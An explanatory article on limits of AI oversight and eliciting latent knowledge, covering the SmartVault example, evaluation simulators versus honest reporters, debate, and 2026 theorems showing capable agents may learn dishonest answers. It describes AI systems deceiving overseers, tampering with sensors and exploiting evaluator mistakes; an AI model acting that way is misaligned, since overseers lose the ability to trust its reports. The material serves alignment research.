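# Inaccessible information and the computational limits of those who oversee AI systems

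## Overseers and what they have to check

The overseer of an AI system is the person, group or automated process that judges the system's outputs and supplies its training signal. Oversight is straightforward when the overseer could have done the work unaided. It becomes difficult when the system has more computation, time or data than the overseer, who may then be unable to check the system's claims, find out what information it has, or work out and copy its strategies. Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system accurately. The theory behind them draws on computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

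Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, described the difficulty in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2018). Suppose an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or reject it because nobody understands it. Rejecting designs for that reason means permanently giving up a large range of things the system could do.

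Blind approval amounts to judging decisions by their results. Christiano compared it to running a company by rewarding whatever raises profit, without asking how, and he had serious concerns about its safety. He preferred overseers to reward a decision because they understand why it is good. Judging by results also requires waiting for them, and it works only for outcomes that somebody can measure.

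Refusal also carries risks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that AI systems which pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences may be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to deploy them whatever the risk. In a later interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that a society which has delegated most of its cognitive work to AI may find no comparably efficient alternative if it wants to take the work back. These forecasts about incentives could be wrong. The dilemma would also be much less serious if overseers could check an argument without following all of it.

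### Where the overseer's judgement enters

During training, the system produces outputs, the overseer scores them, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. At one minute each, a million judgements would take one person more than eight working years. Developers can instead collect fewer human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to score the remaining outputs.

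The same judgement can determine what a finished system does. Christiano and his co-authors illustrate this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best. Nobody has to understand the actions, many of which are far too complicated for people to follow. Anything the judges fail to notice in the videos does not affect the choice.

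Some mistakes by the overseer do little harm. Christiano remarked in the 2018 interview that a judge who erred at random 40 percent of the time would be fine, because the errors average out. A majority vote over about a hundred independent judgements of that quality would be right roughly 98 percent of the time. Systematic errors do not average out, and training tends to exploit them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes are also unlikely to resemble human ones, which reviewers have practice in spotting. Agents that share weights and training data may all make the same mistakes, in which case a vote among them would add little.

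Overseers are limited in several ways. No one can repeat by hand the arithmetic that a large neural network performs for a single answer. An inspector with one afternoon cannot read a year of records, and an overseer with a fixed budget can ask an expert only so many questions. Overseers also see the world only through particular cameras, logs and reports.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add a limit that can't be measured in computing steps, which is that the framing of true evidence can affect how a human interprets it. In their formal model of a debate between AI systems, a debater can win with a correct answer and still choose, among the winning arguments, those that convey something extra to the judge. An overseer who reaches the right verdict may therefore also come away with other beliefs that the debater selected.

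### Missing data and missing computation

An overseer can fail because it lacks data or because it lacks computation, and the two problems have different remedies. For example, if a thief swaps the SmartVault's diamond for a good fake, the camera's picture stays the same, so the overseer lacks the data to detect the theft. Whether the real diamond is still on its pedestal is a latent variable, a feature of the world that a given party cannot observe directly and can only infer. The overseer cannot determine this by thinking longer about the picture alone, but a sensor that tests the stone might reveal it.

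As an example of missing computation, suppose the overseer also has the building plans and the complete list of commands that the actuators will carry out. Together, these determine whether the machinery will move the diamond. But there may be thousands of commands that affect one another, and the overseer cannot work out their combined effect. It would need a longer calculation, because in principle it already has any information that another camera would supply.

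In practice the two shortfalls usually occur together. A lobbyist who briefs a legislator tends to know facts that the legislator does not, and to have spent far more hours working out what they imply. *Eliciting latent knowledge* combines the shortfalls more precisely. Its model predicts the video from the camera's earlier footage and the list of actions, which the human evaluators also see. Neither the model nor the evaluators observe the diamond itself. If the model correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because somebody is about to tamper with the camera, then the tampering must be part of the model's calculation, even though the evaluators could not infer it from the same evidence.

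More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they decline to rely on sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all of them at once. They also regard it as dangerous and unstable for owners to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that oversight can fail even when the overseer is more capable than the system it oversees. Suppose a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A, and U is the measure of value that B wants A to maximise. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y). If the estimate is efficient relative to A, meaning that A knows nothing that would let it predict where the estimate errs, then A can expect the most reward by doing what B wants. The entry argues that this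 condition is difficult to meet even when B is smarter than A.

Plagiarism, an early example of Christiano's, shows why. An agent whose task is to make original art might copy an obscure picture instead. The agent has the information that it copied and which picture it used. The overseer would have to compare the result with every picture in existence. It lacks the computation for this if it has access to them all, and the data if it doesn't. Greater general ability does not fix either problem, because the overseer needs the particular facts on which the agent acted.

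### Finding, checking, understanding and reproducing

Finding a strategy, checking that it works, understanding why it works, and reproducing it are four separate tasks that can require enormously different amounts of effort. Discussions of oversight often don't distinguish between them.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it, as factoring shows. Someone looking for the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn, starting with 2, will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but checking the proposed factors 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. For a well-chosen number of 600 digits, an ordinary computer can still do the multiplication in a moment, while no published method would find the factors on conventional computers within any practical time.

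Some claims cannot be proved by showing a single example. Suppose a player of a board game says that the opponent has no winning reply in a certain position. Showing one good move does not prove this, because the player needs an answer to every reply, and each answer must hold up against every further reply. If the game must end within ten moves, five by each side, and each turn offers thirty legal moves, then a complete analysis covers 30<sup>10</sup> lines of play, or about 590 trillion. The player could shorten the check by handing over a playbook with one prepared answer to each opposing move, but the playbook would still contain 30<sup>5</sup> lines, or 24.3 million, and every further exchange of moves would multiply that by thirty. An interactive proof, in which the checker questions the claimant instead of reading a playbook, can require far less checking. Many claims about security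 have the same structure as the claim about the game, because they are true only if the defence has an answer to whatever an intruder tries.

Complexity theory gives these differences names:

- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of the input's length.
- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, such as a pair of factors, that a computer can check within that kind of limit.
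- PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that stays within that kind of limit, however long it runs.
- An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a given type in a single step.
- A simplicity prior is a preference, among explanations that fit the data equally well, for the one with the shortest description.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but nobody has even proved that P is smaller than PSPACE. Deciding which player can force a win in the board game Hex, on boards of any size, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

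Theorists often model the overseer as a machine that can solve problems in P. This is only a rough fit, because the theory counts a method as fast even if its number of steps is the cube of the input's length, and such a method would need 10<sup>18</sup> steps on a transcript of a million words. Holland and colleagues use an oracle to represent human judgement or other outside feedback, such as search results and sensor readings. The simplicity prior comes from learning theory. It matters for oversight because training must select one of many models that fit the overseer's data equally well.

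A person can check an answer without understanding how it was found. Multiplying 83 by 97, for example, is enough to verify that they are factors of 8,051, but it doesn't show how anyone found them. Issa Rice and Wei Dai tried to define the difference between understanding and checking in the comments under Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Rice, who credited Dai with the idea, proposed that an action is "understandable" if a human can understand its rationale without AI assistants, and "evaluable" if the human can carry out some procedure, with the help of AI assistants, that evaluates the rationale. Rice allowed that some actions might not even be evaluable.

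Dai then distinguished the kind of understanding the human has from the amount of help they receive. On Dai's version, an action counts as understandable if the human ends up with the rationale in their own head, even if AI assistants answered questions or gave lectures to get them there. It counts as evaluable if the human runs or takes part in a procedure that scores the action, whether or not they ever grasp the rationale as a whole. Christiano replied that he does not use the two words this way, so the terms are Rice's and Dai's and not part of his proposals.

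If a team of people and AI assistants could divide the physics argument for the accelerator into small steps, check each one and combine the verdicts into a reliable score, the overseer would have good grounds to approve the design even if no one on the team understood it. Most work on scalable oversight pursues this kind of evaluation. Its weak point is the reliability of the score, which is only as good as the procedure behind it because nobody can compare it with an understanding of the whole argument.

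Reproducing a strategy is also distinct from the other tasks. Anyone can understand factoring by trial division, but nobody can carry it out on a 600-digit number. Holland and colleagues therefore ask that an oversight method stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation being assessed. Conversely, Dai observed that people who cannot understand a complex or subtle strategy may be unable to copy it from an AI system that works against their interests. Copying does not always require understanding, since a person can run a second copy of a program without knowing how it works. But the copy will pursue the same goals as the original, and using the strategy for other ends requires knowing at least which parts of it serve which purpose.

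### From informed oversight to latent knowledge

Christiano began writing about informed oversight in 2016, while working on ways to train AI systems on an overseer's approval. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed amplification, which strengthens an overseer by letting it split a question among many assistants. That same year, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In 2020 Christiano called knowledge that a model may use internally but that training cannot reliably bring out "inaccessible information". He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and that December it published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named after the problem of training a capable model to report honestly what it believes about things the overseer cannot observe. The announcement, *ARC's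 first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

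## What makes information inaccessible

In 2020, Christiano defined accessible information in terms of two mechanisms, checking and transfer. A fact is accessible by checking if the overseer can verify it, using other accessible facts where necessary. It is accessible by transfer if the simplest model that gives some accessible facts also gives this one correctly, without further training. Accessible information is the smallest set of facts that includes every fact checking or transfer can reach from facts already in the set, and all other information is inaccessible.

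The set of all facts is also closed, since nothing lies outside it, so the word "smallest" is necessary. To build the smallest set, the overseer starts with whatever she can verify unaided, adds whatever she can learn from that through checking and transfer, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new.

Checking a claim can include running experiments. An overseer who can run randomised trials can test claims about what people would do under the trial's conditions, but not claims about conditions that nobody can create.

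Transfer works because a program that does one job usually does others too. The shortest program that gives the right weekday for every date from 1901 to 2000 would add a leap day every fourth year. It would also be right for untested dates after 2000, until the end of February 2100, when it would go wrong because 2100 is not a leap year.

### A lamp in a tower

An invented example shows how the set grows. A watchman lives alone in a locked tower, and the town below can see only whether his lamp is lit. He repeats a three-hour routine day and night. He sleeps for an hour with the lamp out, writes letters for an hour with it lit, and plays cards for an hour, tossing a coin to decide whether to light the lamp.

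The town records whether the lamp is lit every hour for one year. It then stops recording and trains a model on the record. The simplest accurate model is a short program with a counter that cycles through 1, 2 and 3. The program prints "dark" at 1, "lit" at 2 and "even odds" at 3.

| Fact | Joins the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lamp was lit in a given hour of the first year | Round 1 | The town looked |
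| How many hours it was lit in that year | Round 2 | The town can count its records |
| The chance that it is lit in a given hour of the second year | Round 2 | The same program, left running, prints it |
| The expected number of lit hours in the second year (4,380) | Round 3 | The town can add up the chances |
| Whether the watchman is asleep in a given hour | Never | The program tracks his routine but prints nothing about sleep |
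| What he writes in his letters | Never | The letters have no effect on the lamp |

A fourth round adds nothing. The letters remain inaccessible because no model needs them to predict the lamp, so nobody could extract them from one. The watchman's sleep also remains inaccessible, even though he is asleep exactly when the counter is at 1. To report his sleep, the program would need another instruction connecting the value 1 with the word "asleep". The lamp record cannot show whether that instruction is right, because a program that printed "keeping watch in the dark" at the same hours would predict the lamp equally well.

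The town could check the missing connection with one visit, if somebody climbs the tower during an hour when the counter stands at 1 and finds the watchman asleep. As long as he keeps to his routine, information about his sleep in all the other hours then becomes accessible too.

The example is too small to give the program any advantage over the town, since patient observers could find the three-hour rhythm themselves. They would have much less chance with a model that tracks thousands of interacting quantities.

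### Hidden facts inside a predictor

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Its developers can train it by comparing its predictions with her words. A detailed representation of her thoughts would improve those predictions, so training may well produce one. But the model outputs only predictions of her words, so the developers cannot get a direct answer to the question "What is Alice thinking?" They can only ask what she would say in various situations and draw their own conclusions.

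Answering a question about what Alice is thinking would take extra machinery to translate the model's internal representation into a description people understand. Christiano calls this step the "last mile". A model that predicts Alice's words may already do almost all the work needed to describe her thoughts, but the simplest such model would leave this step out, because it adds complexity without improving the predictions. Training the model to give plausible answers about her thoughts would add some machinery, though it might be an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the overseer would judge correct.

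Several of his other examples pair a visible effect with a hidden cause. An overseer can check what a computer screen shows but may be unable to check whether an intruder controls the computer. She can wait to see whether a machine breaks tomorrow, but she cannot see the damage inside a component.

Another example is the difference between a convincing argument and a correct one. Anyone can find out whether an argument convinces a judge by presenting it. The judge's reaction depends partly on whether the argument is correct, but also on its style and the judge's existing opinions. A model that predicts the reaction may therefore keep track of which arguments are correct without ever reporting it.

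Researchers have used hidden Markov models to test whether predictors hold hidden facts. These are processes that move at random among unseen states and produce a visible symbol at each move. The watchman's lamp is one, and its pattern of dark, lit and random is the introductory example in Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. The best possible predictor of such a process keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it with every symbol.

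Suppose a newcomer to the town sees the lamp dark for one hour and lit for the next. Only sleep followed by letters can produce that sequence, so the newcomer can be certain that the card game comes next. The lamp will then be dark and then lit in the two hours after the game, although the odds of it being lit during the game remain even. A good predictor therefore needs to track the hidden state even when this doesn't affect its next output.

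Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on more complicated processes. They were able to recover belief states with a linear formula from the networks' activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. In one process, many different belief states led to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² for distances between next-symbol predictions was only 0.31.

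In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the same thing in ordinary language models that nobody trained for the purpose. They gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed themselves. Linear formulas recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state carried in the activations with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that the models were using this information.

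These processes have only a few hidden states, and Balcells and colleagues selected ones that the models predict well. More importantly, the researchers knew each process, so they could calculate the correct belief states and fit their formulas to them. An overseer who wants to learn about Alice's thoughts has no correct answers to fit a formula to.

### Newton's laws and trained intuition

Scientists also infer hidden things from visible ones. Physicists concluded that electrons exist from the behaviour of objects large enough to see, and the main argument for a theory may be that its predictions have been good so far. Christiano considers scientific theories typical examples of inaccessible knowledge, but says they do not worry him much because they are usually extremely simple. People can write down a short law, work out what it implies in new cases and look for a case where it fails.

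Intuition worries him more. Someone may sense that Alice dislikes them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. Asked why, they may be able to say little except that their intuitions formed over many years and have a good record. Trained neural networks are more like these intuitions than like a theory. They have many parts that nobody can examine separately, so some parts could contain errors that haven't shown up in the record.

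Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) restates the problem with an example from physics. Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Researchers there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions far into the future. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, since they are surely the most compact way to make such predictions. But nobody can read the laws off the network's millions of weights.

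The researchers might train the network to describe in words what is really happening. Since they do not know the true laws, they can reward it only for predicting accurately and for giving short, plausible descriptions. A short, plausible description can still be far from the truth.

Flint attributes the difficulty to building systems by search, where training searches a large space of possible programs for one whose outputs score well. He compares this to a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of every shape and another only scores them. On his account, people need to look inside a model to tell whether it is honest, or else rely more on design, as the makers of aeroplanes and microwave ovens do. Whether information is accessible would then depend partly on engineering methods, since people who understand a system's mechanism might be able to learn facts that they couldn't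 learn by scoring its outputs.

In the comments, Christiano agreed that design's success in other fields is a reason for hope, but noted that search was badly outperforming it in AI. He thought AI systems might eventually do the designing and narrow the gap. Another commenter, who works on learning algorithms that people write by hand and can read, reported that inaccessible information remains a very hard problem there too, because what such an algorithm learns from a library of books is still unreadable.

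Flint's example is easier to check than Christiano's. If the network did state Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers could calculate orbits from it and compare them with observed orbits. The law's predictions would be accessible by checking, even if its explanation of the orbits remained open to argument. The researchers would have no comparable test for a statement about Alice's thoughts.

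A reader also questioned whether the network would have found Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted the sky without them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a close version of Flint's thought experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new ones with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output gravitational forces, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied.

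The results were nonsensical and differed across five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a single mass, and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

A later experiment found that the outcome depends on how many past positions the network can use. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simulated orbits. When a network could use the last 100 positions, its activations contained the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the gravitational force less precisely, at about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

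The networks with the longer view resembled Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. They also predicted better, so Flint's presumption that accurate prediction leads to Newton's law fails in these experiments, though the networks were small and the orbits idealised. His argument about rewarding plausible descriptions does not depend on that presumption, but its failure means that the law researchers hope to extract may not be in the network. Even when a network does represent the force, researchers still have to extract it. Liu and colleagues point out that their network does not output Newton's equations, and that they found the force only because they knew to look for it.

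### Where the definition is uncertain

The definition refers to the simplest model, but a program's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, and ordinary training does not reliably find the shortest program. The orbit experiments illustrate the second problem. Changing how much of the past the network received as input changed which hidden quantities it tracked, even though the planets and the laws governing them stayed the same. Any list of accessible facts therefore holds only for a particular way of training.

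A reader also asked Christiano why he counted the simplest model's answers as accessible when they might be false or misleading. He replied that a fact counts as accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly. The weight of Neptune is not accessible just because a model outputs a number for it. The reader then observed that an overseer who cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer has little reason to trust either. Under this definition, a fact can be accessible even if the overseer cannot tell that it is.

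Christiano sketched a version that he described as more formal but less correct. It treats each question as a function from possible worlds to answers, and gives each function a code. A new question is accessible by transfer if the simplest rule that maps the codes of all accessible questions to their true answers also gives the true answer for the new code. But adding one more accessible question can change which rule is simplest, and the new rule may give a wrong answer where the old one gave the right one, so there may be no single smallest set of questions closed under transfer.

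Some claims are also easier to check than others. Christiano simplifies by asking whether somebody could test a claim even once during training, which is enough in the watchman's case. But a test that requires an expedition will not provide thousands of training examples.

Better instruments can change what an overseer is able to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet remained a latent variable until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree.

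Information can be latent without being inaccessible. The astronomers had worked out roughly where Neptune was before anybody saw it. But an overseer may have the same data as a system, as with the SmartVault, and still be unable to infer what the system infers from it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its laser measurements straight to a human operator, who cannot interpret them, while the drone's software uses them to estimate the shapes of nearby objects.

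Christiano says he does not know whether predictions about the distant future are accessible. During training, developers can check forecasts for the next minute, hour or day, but not for ten years ahead. If the simplest model were a perfect physical simulation, they could run it further ahead and it would stay accurate. But Christiano thinks it is risky to rely on short-term accuracy carrying over to long-term predictions.

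The orbit experiments show how easily transfer can fail. Liu and colleagues gave a network 50 points of an orbit and had it generate the next 50, feeding its own outputs back in. After ordinary training, small initial errors grew, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the training inputs made the predictions far more stable. If transfer is this sensitive with a single planet and a fixed law, a model's good forecasts of a company's next week are weak evidence that it can forecast the next decade.

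### Whether the important facts will be out of reach

Models might learn little of importance that people cannot access. Deduction might justify most interesting conclusions, in which case a system could show the overseer the steps to check. People might also find accessible measures that capture what they care about well enough that they don't need the rest. Christiano lists this possibility among the responses to the problem, but doubts that it will hold over the long term. He is unsure how serious the problem will become, or how soon. He is also concerned that people limited to accessible facts could lose out to systems that use inaccessible ones.

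Some evidence favours the optimists. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board from the moves played. The reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed the right set of legal next moves. The networks had recovered as much of the hidden board as their original task required, and often no more. A model trained to predict visible things may similarly contain less information about their causes than its accuracy suggests.

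However, the orbit network still predicted orbits extremely well without Newton's law, and it behaved as though it used different rules of thumb for different tasks. A large collection of such rules is closer to the intuition that worries Christiano than to a theory people could write down and test. Deduction would not help much either, because a conclusion based on thousands of small regularities may have no short derivation.

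Important hidden facts usually have large visible effects eventually. Tracking these facts therefore improves a model's predictions, but their effects also give the overseer something to check. Checking is difficult when the effects come too late to be useful or when somebody hides them, as an intruder does by keeping the computer's screen looking normal.

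## Why training on checkable answers need not produce honest reports

The owners of the SmartVault would not need to follow a complicated plan if they could ask whether the diamond would still be on its pedestal afterward and trust the answer. The model that predicts the camera's video already has the information to answer this, since its calculation includes any tampering. If the answer were "no", they could reject the plan even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

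Christiano and colleagues describe how developers might train a model to answer questions. They imagine that the predictor first calculates what will happen in the building and then turns the result into a video. A second component, the reporter, receives the result of that calculation and a question, and answers in words. The developers train it on answers that people supply.

People can supply reliable answers only about events they understand. In the simplest plan, a weak AI system operates the vault at first, and people can follow everything it does. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so crudely that anybody would notice. The developers train the reporter on these scenes and hope it will keep answering correctly once a stronger system takes over. This could work, because the most natural way to answer may be to put the predictor's model of the situation into words.

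### Two reporters with the same score

The plan could also fail, because at least two very different reporters would do equally well in training. An honest reporter translates the relevant part of the predictor's calculation into words. An evaluation simulator works out what a human judge would conclude from the footage, the list of actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

To compare the two exactly, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the judge both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence which others, and the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that influence it. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the judge's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as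 "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

The honest reporter would search the points until it found the diamond, then look up which of the judge's categories that point belongs to. The simulator would take only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's network. It would run a copy of the judge's network on these to calculate what the judge would believe about the diamond.

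The judge is right about every training scene, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Once the stronger system finds a plan that would deceive the judge, the honest reporter says that the diamond is gone, while the simulator says that it is safe. A vault that chose its plans by the simulator's answers would favour plans that deceive the judge, just as it did when it chose them by the video alone.

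### Short to describe, costly to run

Christiano argued in 2020 that a preference for simple models could favour the simulator. Suppose a model already predicts everything the overseer can check, including the overseer's own scores. To turn it into an evaluation simulator, training only has to make it replace a question such as "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to that question will score best?" and output the result. An honest reporter needs the "last mile" of translation, which may take far longer to describe.

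The substitution would work poorly in a weak model, which cannot predict its overseer well, but the simulator becomes a more serious competitor as models improve.

A program with a short description can still take a lot of computation to run, such as one that searches every line of play in a board game. Christiano expected the simulator to need some extra computation, because it would work out the truth and then what to say about it. An honest reporter could stop after the first step. Developers might therefore try to reward models for computing less. However, Christiano thought that the preference for simple models was important to performance, and that developers who replaced it with a preference for models that compute less would become less competitive.

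### An engineer and 10,000 pieces of code

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Invented numbers can illustrate how the two reporters would score, assuming that the honest reporter recognises every fault and the simulator predicts all the engineer's verdicts except random slips.

The engineer labels 10,000 snippets correctly, so both reporters match every label. The reporters then judge 1,000 harder snippets. The engineer would miss faults in 400 of these and be right about the other 600. The honest reporter is right about all 1,000, and the simulator is right about only 600. But if the engineer marked their answers, the simulator would score 1,000 and the honest reporter 600, so further training on this batch would favour the simulator.

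Suppose that 100 of the original labels are wrong because the engineer always approves code that crashes on an empty list. The simulator learns this habit and still matches all 10,000 labels, while the honest reporter matches 9,900. If the engineer had made 100 random mistakes instead, neither reporter could have predicted them, and both would have matched 9,900.

| Snippets and marking | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
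|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in training, all labels right | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 in training, 100 labels wrong at random | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 in training, 100 labels wrong in a learnable way | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 harder ones, marked by the engineer | 600 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 harder ones, marked against the truth | 1,000 | 600 |

Christiano and colleagues see several promising ways to deal with wrong labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when the judge is confident that another is clearly better, and could train a second AI system to point out how the judge might be mistaken. They could also search for the few training examples that most influence how the reporter handles hard questions, and relabel them more carefully. Collecting a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think might be achievable.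 They focus on perfect labels because training could still produce the simulator even then.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a node for each relevant fact, decision and score, and arrows for the causal influences between them. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker can observe that fact. A fact that is latent for the developers has no arrow into the score, because they cannot give feedback on something they do not observe. A change of circumstances, such as a switch to harder code, changes the probabilities attached to the nodes. An agent is "robustly capable" in a set of circumstances if it achieves the highest possible expected score in each of them.

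The paper distinguishes the diagram of the real environment from the agent's own model of it, here called A. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. The answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = ŷ | observations).

An honest agent reports whichever value it considers most probable. One of the paper's examples is a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. He ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal, so his decision is honest but not truthful.

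This definition ignores how confident the agent is. A reporter that puts the chance of a theft at 45 percent counts as honest if it answers that the diamond is safe, though the vault's owners would probably prefer to hear the 45 percent. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question about probabilities would need a different definition.

According to Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The engineer's habit with empty lists is learnable, but random slips are not. The agent gets the highest score by agreeing with the evaluator, so it gives the mistaken answer. It does not believe that answer, because a robustly capable agent also has an accurate model of its environment.

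The claim about accurate models comes from an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, provided that the best decision depends on the circumstances and the agent's answers do not alter the facts that determine its score.

Learnable mistakes guarantee that an agent that does perfectly in training will give some false answers, but not that it will simulate the evaluator on every question. Friedl and colleagues conclude that the dishonest agent is an evaluation simulator. That would follow if the agent achieved the top score in all possible circumstances, since it would then have to agree with the evaluator everywhere, but training only tests the circumstances it includes. Under the paper's definitions, a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest. In the code example, a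 third reporter could be honest about everything except crashes on empty lists. It would match all 10,000 flawed labels, and it would still report the 400 hidden faults in the harder batch if none of them involved empty lists.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two scoring rules. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, the same answers are best under both rules, so an agent that follows the second rule everywhere does as well there as an honest one.

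This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem only rules out producing an honest agent with certainty, so a method that succeeded 999 times out of 1,000 would be compatible with it. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour some capable agents over others, for instance by examining their internal activations or penalising long calculations. Ordinary training also favours some agents, since it tends to find simpler functions first, but Christiano's argument suggests that this could favour the simulator.

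The paper also assumes that all agents make the best possible use of their models of the world, which sets aside differences in computation. The theorems therefore do not settle whether developers could exploit one of the honest reporter's few possible advantages over the simulator, which is that it needs less computation. A further assumption, that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. The risk in Theorem 5.2 therefore exists even when the agent and the developers share all their concepts.

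### Collecting more informative labels

Developers might look for training examples on which the two reporters give different answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anybody used them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitated the observer would give the same wrong answer and lose points.

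However, a better simulator would avoid this mistake, because it could apply human knowledge more thoroughly than any single observer, check all 100 weaknesses, and find number 9. It would miss the tampering only when the predictor had missed it too, and in those cases the honest reporter would also be wrong. The new labels therefore still don't favour the honest reporter over the simulator. The simulator would go wrong later, when the stronger system exploited a property of transistors that people don't know about.

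AI assistants might be able to teach people about such things. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that methods like debate and amplification train these assistants successfully, but they think the approach could still fail, because training a network to make predictions may take less computation than helping people understand what it has learned. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does may take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. If the vault's owners can use only slightly more computation than the original system did, that system may still rely on facts that neither they nor their assistants have discovered.

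### Ontology mismatch

Developers could instead search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, which Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalisation. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video but would not know how to use it to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

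This is an example of ontology mismatch, in which an AI system models the world in terms of different things than people do. The system might work at a lower level, using atoms where people think of solid objects, or at a higher level, forecasting events from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to individuals' beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that fit neither description. They point out that researchers can recognise some structures inside large language models, but many others remain obscure.

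A mismatch does not make translation impossible. In one thought experiment, aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the program. Discovering its rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. Finding the parts of the running program that correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years, and the right correspondence could be obvious once found. But the researchers who proposed the thought experiment want a procedure that would recognise the correct translation for any model, and they do not have one.

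It can also be difficult to say what a correct translation is. Suppose a model represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and somebody asks it whether a chair is the same one that stood there a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the model should answer yes, even though nothing in its representation stayed the same. If somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one, the model should answer no. The chair looks the same in both cases, but for different reasons, so a good translation has to preserve the causes that people care about.

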